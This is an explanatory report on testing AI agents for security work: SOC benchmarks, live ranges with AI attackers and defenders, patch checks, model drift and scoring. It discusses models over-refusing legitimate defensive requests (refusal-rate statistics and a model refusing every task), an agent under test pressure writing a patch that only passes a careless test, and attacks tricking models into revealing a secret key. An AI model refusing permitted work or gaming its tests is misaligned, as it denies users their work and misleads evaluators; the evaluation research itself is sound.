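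The harness records every tool call, with its parameters and result. A script then removes the models' names, and a person or a language model grades each run from 1 to 10. If the agent skipped tool calls that the task required, the grade cannot exceed 6, however good the answer sounds. For example, an agent that declares a file malicious without looking it up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, has made up its answer, even if the answer is right. When the task is to write an automated workflow, the harness runs the workflow to see whether it works. Crashes and timeouts count towards a separate reliability figure.

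The cap catches agents that never looked, but it could miss one that looked in the wrong place, as GPT-4o did with the inbox-rule question in ExCyTIn-Bench. A grader has to read the log of tool calls to notice that mistake.

Some of Elastic's choices make the test easier to repeat but less like a real investigation. The stand-in for the malicious file carries the hash (a digital fingerprint) of the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus engines flag by design. VirusTotal therefore returns the same verdict every time, and nobody has to handle real malware. But the EICAR hash is well known, and if a model recognised it and correctly said the file was harmless, its answer would count as wrong under Elastic's answer key. One of the hunting prompts names the backdoor and tells the agent to look for BluetoothService.exe, so it tests guided search. Like SIABench's 25 cases, the prompts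 include no harmless incident to catch an agent that always raises the alarm.

Elastic reports that the ranking of models changes with the task. A model that reasons very well in an open-ended hunt can be mediocre at a response that requires several steps in a fixed order. A firm that picks a model by its overall average could therefore choose the wrong one for its intended work.

### SOC-bench and the staged incident

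Cai and colleagues, by contrast, argue against grading an agent's methods. Their proposed benchmark, SOC-bench, would score only outcomes, because AI systems may find better ways to work than human teams do. It would still require each outcome to cite concrete evidence, such as particular log entries. This requirement narrows the disagreement, because an agent could not simply assert a conclusion.

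SOC-bench is a conceptual design and has no model results yet. It recreates the network and the response in the Colonial Pipeline ransomware incident, and divides the work into five tasks:

- detecting that a large attack is under way;
- examining the affected file systems;
- working out which data the attacker took;
- identifying the attacker and its techniques from the traces;
- recommending how to contain the attack.

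To copy a real SOC, the benchmark should give the AI system no more information about the attacker than the human team had, and no hints about how the tasks depend on one another. The system then has to discover for itself that, say, the file examination could help with containment. The benchmark should also avoid relying on any current AI technique, since such techniques may soon go out of use.

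In the detection task, the agent must judge at regular intervals, for example every 30 minutes, whether the activity is isolated, localised or part of a campaign across many machines. Besides logs and alerts, it gets helpdesk tickets, such as a complaint from an employee who cannot open a shared drive. The tickets usually arrive after the logs and alerts, so an agent that waits for them will recognise the attack late, and a single verdict at the end would hide that delay.

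A recorded attack is a weak test of containment because the agent can't change its course. If at minute 60 the agent recommends disconnecting the file servers, the logs for minute 90 will still show the attacker encrypting them. A grader can compare the recommendation with what experts would have done, but cannot observe whether it would have worked.

### Attackers that react

To observe that, the tester needs an attacker who is still present. A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines built for practising attacks and defence, and in most ranges the machines are passive. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put an AI attacker and AI defenders into the same network. They first ran the attacker without defenders, then repeated the scenario with defenders that closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack.

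The defenders were tested in three placements: one agent guarding a single machine on a critical path, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent with full control over all machines. On MHBench, a platform for building cyber ranges, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are files or codes planted on the target machines. In two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, it collected every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective placement. In a military-style scenario on a commercial range, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a company-style scenario, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

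One run shows why the tester has to score the outcome. In the company-style scenario, the small model alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of a system. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. A benchmark that measured only the time to detection would have ranked alias2-mini first.

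Counting captured machines can mislead too, because a defender can stop any attack by switching off the network. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that combines how far the attacker got, how much damage it did to important systems, and how much disruption the defender caused. The paper measures these throughout the exercise, so a defender who recovers everything in the last five minutes scores worse than one who lost nothing.

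Their own system combines fixed response rules with a language model, and they tested it in two networks that include industrial equipment. In one attack, the intruder kept signing in again with a stolen credential. The rules alone ended each session and would have done so forever, but with the language model added, the system blocked the credential. The tests also showed that language models can be too slow, a problem that can't be seen in tests on recorded logs. When the team fed raw logs directly to language models, even the best one would have had to read 3.7 times faster to keep up.

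Live tests are hard to repeat, especially when the attacker adapts. In Simbian's test, two runs start from the same records, which the agent's actions don't change. In a live range, each side's actions change what the other sees. Suppose the defender resets the clerk's password after four minutes in one run and after seven in the next. In the first run, the attacker loses access. In the second, it has already created a spare account, so it stays in the network and moves to the file server, and the defender faces a situation that didn't arise in the first run. Random variation in the models' wording and choice of actions is enough to cause this kind of divergence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that each run unfolds differently.

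A few runs are weak evidence of how well a defender performs. A defender that stops the attacker 70% of the time will still stop it in all three runs of a three-run test about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The defender's score also depends on the attacker. If the attacker's model alias switches to a stronger snapshot between March and June, the score may fall even though the defender hasn't changed.

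Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count the attacker's progress as an advantage, because attackers and defenders improve together and the test never becomes too easy. They are right, but this also makes scores from different years impossible to compare. If attackers succeed 30% of the time in both 2026 and 2027, both sides may have improved greatly or neither may have improved. To track defenders over time, a tester needs to freeze at least one attacker, including its snapshot, harness, tools and budget, and run every new defender against it.

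Boboila and colleagues chose a more repeatable attacker. It follows seven attack chains with prepared fallbacks, so it obtains another credential when the first stops working and tries another path when a machine becomes unreachable. It does not adapt its strategy to the defender, a problem the team leaves open. A fixed attacker is useful for comparing defenders, but a defender with a predictable habit may score better than it would against an attacker that could learn to exploit that habit.

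### Checking a patch

Software repair has a more mechanical test of success, since a program can run the repaired software. A thorough check asks four things:

1. Does the software still build, that is, can the computer turn the changed source code into a working program?
2. Do the project's existing tests still pass?
3. Does the known exploit, or an input that used to trigger the flaw, now fail?
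4. Does the software still do everything that its legitimate users need?

*CVE-Bench* tests agents on repairing 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects, including the image library Pillow and the video downloader yt-dlp. After the agent has finished, the harness copies a hidden file of security tests into the project and runs them, so the agent cannot tailor its patch to the tests. The patch must pass all of them, because an attacker can still exploit a partly fixed flaw. The harness also runs the project's older tests and rejects any patch that breaks existing features.

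A wrong patch can pass if the tests have gaps. Suppose the file server in the invented firm has a flaw that lets an attacker take control by sending a file name longer than 255 characters. The known exploit uses a name of exactly 300 characters, and the existing tests use only short names. The following three patches all build, pass the existing tests and stop the known exploit.

| Patch | What is still wrong | What would expose it |
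|---|---|---|
| Reject names of exactly 300 characters | A name of 301 characters still gives the attacker control | Variations on the exploit |
| Reject names longer than 20 characters | Employees can no longer open many of their own files | Tests with ordinary long names |
| Check the length when a user uploads a file, but not when a user renames one | The same attack works through the rename command | Tests of every command that handles file names |

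The first patch would pass a careless test, and an agent under pressure to pass might well write it. The third is an honest mistake that experienced programmers also make. In CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents write inputs that reproduce known vulnerabilities, some of these inputs also crashed the versions that were supposed to be fixed. These crashes and a separate search of current code revealed 17 incomplete patches and 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Comparing an agent's patch with the developers' own fix is therefore an unreliable way to grade it, because the developers' fix may be incomplete and a different patch may also be correct.

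### What the Cyber Index covers

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched its Cyber Index on 25 September 2026 to help organisations choose models for security work. It combines three tests:

| Test | Size or answer key | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | 120 unpublished tasks | Searches a real project for a flaw in a described area, then patches it without breaking legitimate behaviour |
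| DeepsecBench-AA | A list of flaws that experts have verified | Finds flaws in the source code of applications |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 131 tasks, one per project | Finds, reproduces and patches memory errors in programs written in C and C++ |

CyberGym-E2E-AA takes its tasks from *CyberGym-E2E*, a collection of 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. It takes one task per project, which prevents a few large projects from dominating the score.

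An agent that does the whole sequence must succeed at every step, so a single score can hide where it fails. If an agent finds 70% of the flaws, reproduces 80% of those, and correctly patches 75% of the ones it reproduced, it completes only 42% of the tasks (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). A firm that already knows its flaws needs the 75% figure, and would underestimate the agent if it relied on the 42%. DeepsecBench-AA tests the search separately, but it uses a fixed list of flaws, so an agent gets no credit for finding a genuine flaw that the experts missed. Rule-derived labels in a hunt have the same weakness.

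The index reports successes separately from safety blocks, which are cases where a model or its provider refuses a task as potentially dangerous. Separate reporting is useful because refusals can depend on the user's access status. Artificial Analysis does not ask for a working exploit, which should reduce refusals, but attackers also look for flaws and reproduce them.

The name "Cyber Index" is broader than the contents. All three tests give the agent source code and ask it to find flaws, and two also ask for a patch. Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response but has not done so. Vals AI says its own patching test, CyberBench, concentrates on crashes in open-source software and leaves out identity systems, malware analysis and network intrusions. The invented firm could use either the index or CyberBench to choose a model for repairing its file server if it had the server's source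 code, but it would learn little about whether the model could find the intruder on the engineer's laptop.

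## Fixing the model version and the test conditions

If a team repeats its summer test in the autumn and the agent's score falls from 80% to 72%, the provider may have changed the model, a colleague may have updated the harness, or the score may have dropped by chance. The team can only tell these explanations apart if it recorded the summer's test conditions and kept as many of them as it could the same.

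How many test conditions a tester can fix depends on where the model runs. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and a tester who downloads them can run exactly the same model years later. Most of the strongest models are available only as hosted services. The tester sends requests to the provider's servers through an API (an interface for programs) and can't see what produces the replies, so they can fix some of the conditions and only record the rest.

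### The record of conditions

Nobody has settled what the record should contain. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Comments closed in March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, mostly leaves agents to other guides because testing agents raises extra questions, such as how to design the scaffold and configure the sandbox.

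The list below is a reasonable minimum for an agent. The entries are for the invented test of 100 questions about eight phishing intrusions.

| Condition | Example entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot X-2026-09-14 (for downloaded weights, a hash of the files) | An alias moves to a newer snapshot between two runs |
| Quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) | Provider does not disclose it | A compressed copy behaves differently from the full model |
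| Provider and route | Developer's own API, no fallback provider | Another company serves an altered copy under the same name |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Full text, saved with the results | One new sentence makes the agent less thorough |
| Harness | H 2.3, with the exact code version | An update cuts off query results sooner |
| Tools | One log-query tool, no web access | The agent finds a published answer online |
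| Reasoning setting | "High", set explicitly | The provider changes the default |
| Budget | 40 queries and $3 per question | The agent runs out halfway through a long case |
| Account status | Ordinary account, no security approval | The model refuses tasks it would do for an approved user |
| Dates | Start and end time of every run | Nobody can match an odd result to an outage or update |
| Environment | Hash of the log database, version of the questions, ATT&CK release of April 2026 | The answer key or the evidence changes |

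The budget line should list every limit, including those that seemed harmless. In the BOTS v1 runs by Kassianik and colleagues, each attempt could use at most 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash hit this limit in 8 of 93 attempts with a budget of $2.10, and in 14 of 93 with $4.20. A larger budget could not extend those attempts, which may partly explain why doubling it barely raised the score.

The same team reached most models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers. It chose one main provider and two fallbacks for each model, so one score may mix answers from three installations. The record should also state what happens when a provider fails to answer. In an offensive test, six of MiniMax M3's 117 attempts failed because of such errors, and the team counted them as failures. Counting them is right for a firm that wants to know how well the service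 works, but it understates what the model can do when the provider responds.

### Which GPT-4?

Security researchers often leave out the information in the first few rows of the table. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the model, and another nine had this problem for only some of their models. None of the papers discussed the problem.

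The reviewers counted a paper if it lacked even one detail, so the 53 may include papers that named a snapshot but did not say whether they used the API or the chat website. The count does not cover papers published since 2024.

To see how much the missing details could matter, the team rebuilt a published system for detecting hate speech on Twitter. The paper describing that system had said only that it used GPT-4. Recall was 82% with the snapshot gpt-4-0613 and 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview. These percentages fit a test set with 156 hateful tweets, of which the first snapshot caught 128 and the second 64. The second snapshot flagged far fewer tweets, but a larger share of them were hateful, with precision rising from 87% to 96%.

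Evertz and colleagues attribute the later snapshot's lower recall to a higher threshold for what counts as hate, so the fall does not show that the snapshot was worse at understanding tweets. They think a better prompt could probably correct it. They present the experiment as an illustration and warn against treating the size of the effect as general. Elsewhere they list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo, so part of the gap may be between two products with similar names. But someone who read only "GPT-4" could have picked either.

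Alert triage is very different from hate speech detection, but both depend on a threshold. If a new snapshot has a higher threshold for labelling a sign-in malicious, an agent could miss twice as many attacks even if it reads logs just as well as before. A tester who has the snapshot names can at least check for this.

For downloaded models, even the quantisation level may not be enough to identify the version tested. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and tried to trick them into revealing it. Against CodeLlama 7B with 4-bit weights, the attacks succeeded 15% of the time on the copy distributed by Ollama and 58% on the copy distributed by TheBloke. Without quantisation, the rates were 18% and 19%. The description "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" fits both quantised copies, so the table lists a hash of the files among the details to report.

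A precise record also makes it easier to see when a conclusion goes beyond the models tested. Evertz and colleagues use the term surrogate fallacy for applying findings about specific models to other models, often larger and more capable ones, or to whole classes of models, without enough testing. A team commits this fallacy if it tests an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on alert triage and concludes that "language models cannot triage alerts". The reviewers found the fallacy in 34 of the 72 papers (47.2%). This figure is less reliable than the one for missing model details, because the reviewers agreed less about the surrogate fallacy (0.27) than about model identification (0.69), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

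### Drift under one name

Even if a tester records a model's name correctly, the same name may refer to a different system a month later. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study that made this concern well known, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

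The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so a change in GPT-4's usual guess looked like a collapse in ability, and many readers concluded that the model was getting worse. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out this flaw and added 500 composite numbers to the test. It found that neither version of the model was really checking whether numbers were prime, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

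The figures above come from the revised paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites and still finds a large gap. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. The March version recognised these easy cases. The June version answered "composite" almost every time, which is right about half the time on a balanced test. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

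The critics are right to distinguish capability from behaviour. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. But a change in behaviour alone can break a defensive agent. The June version of GPT-4 often put extra text around the code it wrote, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. An agent that added such text to its database queries would get an error every time, unless the harness removed the text.

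People still cite the study as evidence of silent change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, describes the fall from 52% to 10% as happening without any version change, although the two snapshots had different dates in their names. A better example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it within four days, and the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout.

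*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic search for such changes. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities. The team sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back. The probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because other requests on a busy server affect the calculation, so the team compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the usual variation.

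The team found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. If changes are spread evenly, a two-day benchmark run will almost certainly avoid them, but a three-month trial has about a one in five chance of including one. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where the team observed 19 endpoints for a combined total of nearly seven years (an endpoint is one model at one provider). Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which testers might expect to be the most stable. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. A tester who wants an open-weight model to stay fixed should run it on their own machines.

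A later study, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), seems to contradict the finding of no change for OpenAI. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the server configuration behind them. They tested six model names, always with the same account, prompt and settings, and each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, in which Chauvin and colleagues had found no change between June and December 2025, returned 129.

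The two results cover different periods, but both could hold at the same time. A new server or software update may change the fingerprint but barely affect the answers. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the fingerprint covers, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not test whether the answers changed with it. The service includes system prompts, misuse filters and hardware as well as weights. Their evidence shows that a dated model name does not fix all of these, but not that the model's ability kept changing. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer API, so testers can't rely on it in future.

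Checking only the reply to the letter "x" can miss changes that matter for security work. If a provider tightens a filter that reacts only to talk of malware, the reply to "x" will stay the same, but an agent analysing a malicious file will start getting refusals. A tester can check for such changes by also sending a few fixed security questions every day of the test.

Cost limits how much a tester can monitor in this way. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions that the Daily-Bench project, which ran a full benchmark on five models every day for about $5 a day, stopped after 40 days because of the expense. Tracking one model with the letter "x" costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities this method needs.

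### Changes in the harness

A harness can change while the model stays fixed. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that the models had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed the change on 7 April.
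- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep its messages short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

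The API was unaffected, so a team that called Opus 4.6 through it with its own harness and fixed settings would have seen none of these problems. But a team that tested "Opus 4.6" in Claude Code in February and again in late March could have reported a decline in the model. The bug would have been especially hard to notice in a test because it appeared only after an hour's pause. A benchmark that runs without breaks would miss it, while an analyst who returned to an investigation after an hour away might find that the assistant had lost earlier context. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

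### Before and after account verification

Testers should record the account's status because providers deliberately treat security users differently. OpenAI introduced identity checks partly so that its safeguards would interfere with security work less often, and it says that the level of access affects what its models produce. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models on BOTS v1 and on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, before and after OpenAI verified their account.

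| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | BOTS v1 before | BOTS v1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol probably scored higher on the offensive test after verification because its account had fewer restrictions, which would have prevented many refusals. Before verification, it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and each refusal counted as a failure. Terra, which had refused 39 attempts, also improved. Luna had refused only ten, so it had less room to improve.

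The fall on BOTS v1 is harder to explain, because none of the three models had refused anything there. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute it to verification alone. The first BOTS runs took place on 13 July, OpenAI verified the account around 20 July, and the second runs took place on 23 July. OpenAI may also have changed its servers or the models' settings between the runs. The logs do not contain the account status, so the team had to add it from its own knowledge.

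The timestamps in the paper's appendix suggest another possible cause. On 13 July the team started the three GPT-5.6 runs over a little more than two hours. On 23 July it created the logs for eleven models' BOTS runs in the same second. If all those agents searched the same Splunk server at once, slow or failed searches could have lowered every score. This is speculation, but the logs might show whether it happened.

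Luck may also have contributed, since there are only 31 questions and the team did not calculate an uncertainty interval for the change. Sol's right answers fell only from 91 to 86 of 93 attempts, and the rest of its lost points came from using more hints and from which questions it missed. But all three models lost between 12 and 15 points, so luck alone is a less convincing explanation.

To isolate the effect of verification, a team would need a verified and an unverified account at the same time. It could alternate between them question by question, so that any change in the servers affected both equally. The team could also run an open-weight model on its own machine. If that model's score fell between the two dates too, the cause would have to be in the harness, the tools or the logs.

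The word "verified" in a note will soon be ambiguous. The team's "tier 1" status dates from July, before OpenAI introduced two tiers in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists these as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The benefits also depend on the access OpenAI approves for each request. The record should therefore include the exact tier, what it allowed, and the date.

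### Freezing the targets as well

Even with a fixed model and harness, a test can become easier because the world around it has changed. Irregular, an AI security lab, built its *FrontierCyber* benchmark with this in mind. Models try to break into real phones, databases and online services in which Irregular has planted no flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reported its release in June 2026. Real software receives patches, and researchers publish flaws that were secret a month before. By September, a model may be able to find a flaw through a web search that it would have had to discover itself in June.

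Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a dated version of the whole benchmark, which fixes:

- the set of challenges and the version and setup of every target system;
- the objective, such as reading a protected file;
- the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget;
- the method for verifying success and the scoring rules.

Irregular also uses the term "snapshot", but applies it to the test rather than the model. The company allows comparisons only between models that ran on the same version of the test at the same time. It does not compare a June run with a September run, even on identical targets, because the flaws may have become public in between. This rule is stricter than some tests need. A flaw published in July can't affect a frozen model without web access, so the model's September result should match its June one. The rule matters for agents that can search the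 web and for newer models whose training data may describe the flaw.

Defensive tests have the same problem when agents use live services. In the invented firm, the malicious program contacts an outside address. On the Monday of the attack, VirusTotal might have no record of that address, and two weeks later dozens of antivirus companies might list it as dangerous. An agent tested then would have an easier job with the same logs. The tester can prevent this by saving each service's replies during the first run and playing them back in later ones. Kassianik and colleagues stored replies from a service that gives domain registration histories, though they did so to avoid repeated requests.

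### A paired re-run

The team whose score fell from 80% to 72% still needs to know whether anything changed. It ran the same 100 tasks twice, so it can compare the results task by task. Suppose the agent solved 66 tasks both times and failed 14 both times. In the second run, it failed 14 tasks it had solved in the summer and solved 6 it had failed.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 20 tasks whose result changed. If the agent is no better or worse than before, each of these is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses will split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference real, so the 8-point fall could be chance. But the test does not show that the agent stayed the same, since a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise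 of 1.

The team needs the result of each task to do this, because the same 8-point fall can be strong or weak evidence:

| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.27 |

More tasks would make a change like this easier to detect. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the agent would lose 28 and gain 12, and p would be about 0.017.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but they are not, because they are questions about the same eight intrusions. If ten of the 14 losses concern one intrusion, the p-value overstates the evidence for a real decline. Running the unchanged setup twice on the same day would show how many tasks the agent normally gains and loses by chance.

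A small p-value would still not identify the cause of the drop. To find it, the team has to use its record to restore the summer's test conditions one at a time, starting with those it controls. If the model can again solve most of the tasks it now fails with the old version of the harness, the harness update probably caused the drop.

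## Running the test, scoring it and stating the uncertainty

Once the conditions are fixed, the tester runs the agent and scores its output. The tester has to decide what counts as an attempt, a success or a failure, and some of these decisions can change the score more than switching to a new model would.

### From flags to a score

Suppose an agent hunts through 100,000 log records, 2,000 of them malicious. It flags 1,000 records, and 800 of those flags are correct.

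| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 97,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Four common measures come from this table:

- Precision is the share of flagged records that are malicious: 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
- Recall is the share of malicious records that the agent flagged: 800 / 2,000 = 40%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53 here.
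- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the agent flagged: 200 / 98,000 = 0.2%.

F1 is convenient for ranking, but it weights precision and recall equally. An agent with 40% precision and 80% recall would also score 0.53. It would find twice as many malicious records but raise 2,400 false alarms instead of 200. A firm that fears missing an intruder might prefer that agent, while a firm with two analysts probably couldn't use it.

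A false-alarm rate of 1% on 98,000 harmless records would produce 980 false alarms. If the agent still found 800 malicious records, its precision would fall to 45%. At five minutes per false alarm, an analyst would spend about 82 hours on them, compared with 17 hours for the original 200. Precision also falls when attacks are rarer. With only 200 malicious records, the same 40% recall and 1% false-alarm rate would produce 80 correct flags and 998 false ones.

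Plain accuracy is nearly useless here, because the agent in the table scores 98.6% and a program that never flags anything scores 98%.

### Running the same task more than once

An agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next under identical conditions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each token, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

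Setting the temperature to zero should make every run the same, but it did not, partly because of small variations in the servers' arithmetic. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. The same could easily happen in a log investigation, where the first query determines what the agent reads next.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the result. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends averaging the scores of several answers to each question instead.

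The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect, and halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which a 2-point gain took about nine runs to detect and a 1-point gain about 36.

With several runs per task, a tester can report more than the average success rate. Two other measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Suppose the agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, so its average is 30%. Those ten runs form 45 different pairs. In 24 of the pairs at least one run succeeded, so pass@2 is 53%. Both runs succeeded in 3 pairs, so pass^2 is 7%. In general, for c successes in N runs:

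pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. The tester calculates both for each task and averages over the tasks.

In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and extra attempts helped mainly with the ones in between.

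Pass@k matters to a defender only if something can pick out the successful attempt. For a patch, the project's tests can do that, at least roughly. For an investigation, five attempts may name three different addresses, and the analyst still has to work out which is right. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o up to ten times on each ExCyTIn-Bench question and kept the best attempt, which raised the average reward from about 0.29 to 0.62. But they picked the best attempt using the ground truth, which a SOC does not have. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating pass@k as a forecast of what the model could do after more training. A firm that will run the agent once per alert needs the average, and if it plans to act on the answers without checking them, it should also look at pass^k.

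### Refusals, timeouts and errors

Some attempts end without an answer, so the success rate depends on which attempts the tester counts. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 72 are right, 12 are wrong, the model refuses 8, the agent exceeds its budget in 5, and the provider's server fails in 3. A paper could report "accuracy" as 72% (all attempts), 81% (leaving out refusals and server failures) or 86% (only attempts that produced an answer).

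In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench before account verification, with refusals counted as failures. Leaving out the refusals would have raised the score to 100%, because the model succeeded in all 11 attempts that it did not refuse. It scored 87.2% after verification, which suggests that 9.4% was far too low as a measure of its skill and 100% somewhat too high. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so its score of zero does not measure its skill at hacking.

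Refusals depend on the task, so leaving them out does more harm than it would if they were random. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests to language models from a sanctioned competition for defenders. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and the rates for individual models ranged from 6.6% to 19.5%. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. A score that leaves out refusals would therefore underrepresent questions about malware and exploits.

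The number of refusals depends on how a refusal is defined and which attempts are counted. Kassianik and colleagues used a program that detected a refusal when a turn without a tool call contained an apology or policy phrase, or when the provider reported that it had filtered the content. On Cybench they counted only failed attempts that contained a refusal, but on BOTS v1 they counted every attempt that contained one, even if the agent later answered correctly. Claude Fable 5's five refusals on BOTS v1 may therefore include questions it went on to answer correctly.

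The safest main score counts every attempt in the denominator, because a missing answer doesn't help a defender, whatever caused it. The tester should report the number of refusals, timeouts and provider errors next to it, so that readers can calculate the score in other ways. Testers can reasonably rerun an attempt if their own equipment broke, for example if the log server crashed. But they should write that rule down before seeing any scores, because they may otherwise be tempted to look for equipment faults only in disappointing runs.

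### Faults between the model and the score

The model's reply passes through several more steps before it becomes a percentage. A program sends the prompt, decides when the reply ends, extracts the answer, compares it with the key and averages the results. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, call this chain a measurement pipeline. They audited it in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models, and found 15 kinds of fault. Single choices changed some scores by more than 80 points:

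| Choice in the pipeline | Model | Score with it | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the reply at the first line break, which came before any answer | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Allow 5 tokens of output, when the provider's minimum was 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Leave unreadable answers out of the denominator | Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The table's figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4 were badly wrong. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and its 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right options. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scored 70.9% on the same task when the team ran all the models through a common harness that could read their answers.

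The common harness also moved nine of the ten models by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. A firm might have picked a specialised security model from a leaderboard because the model's output happened to suit the answer extractor.

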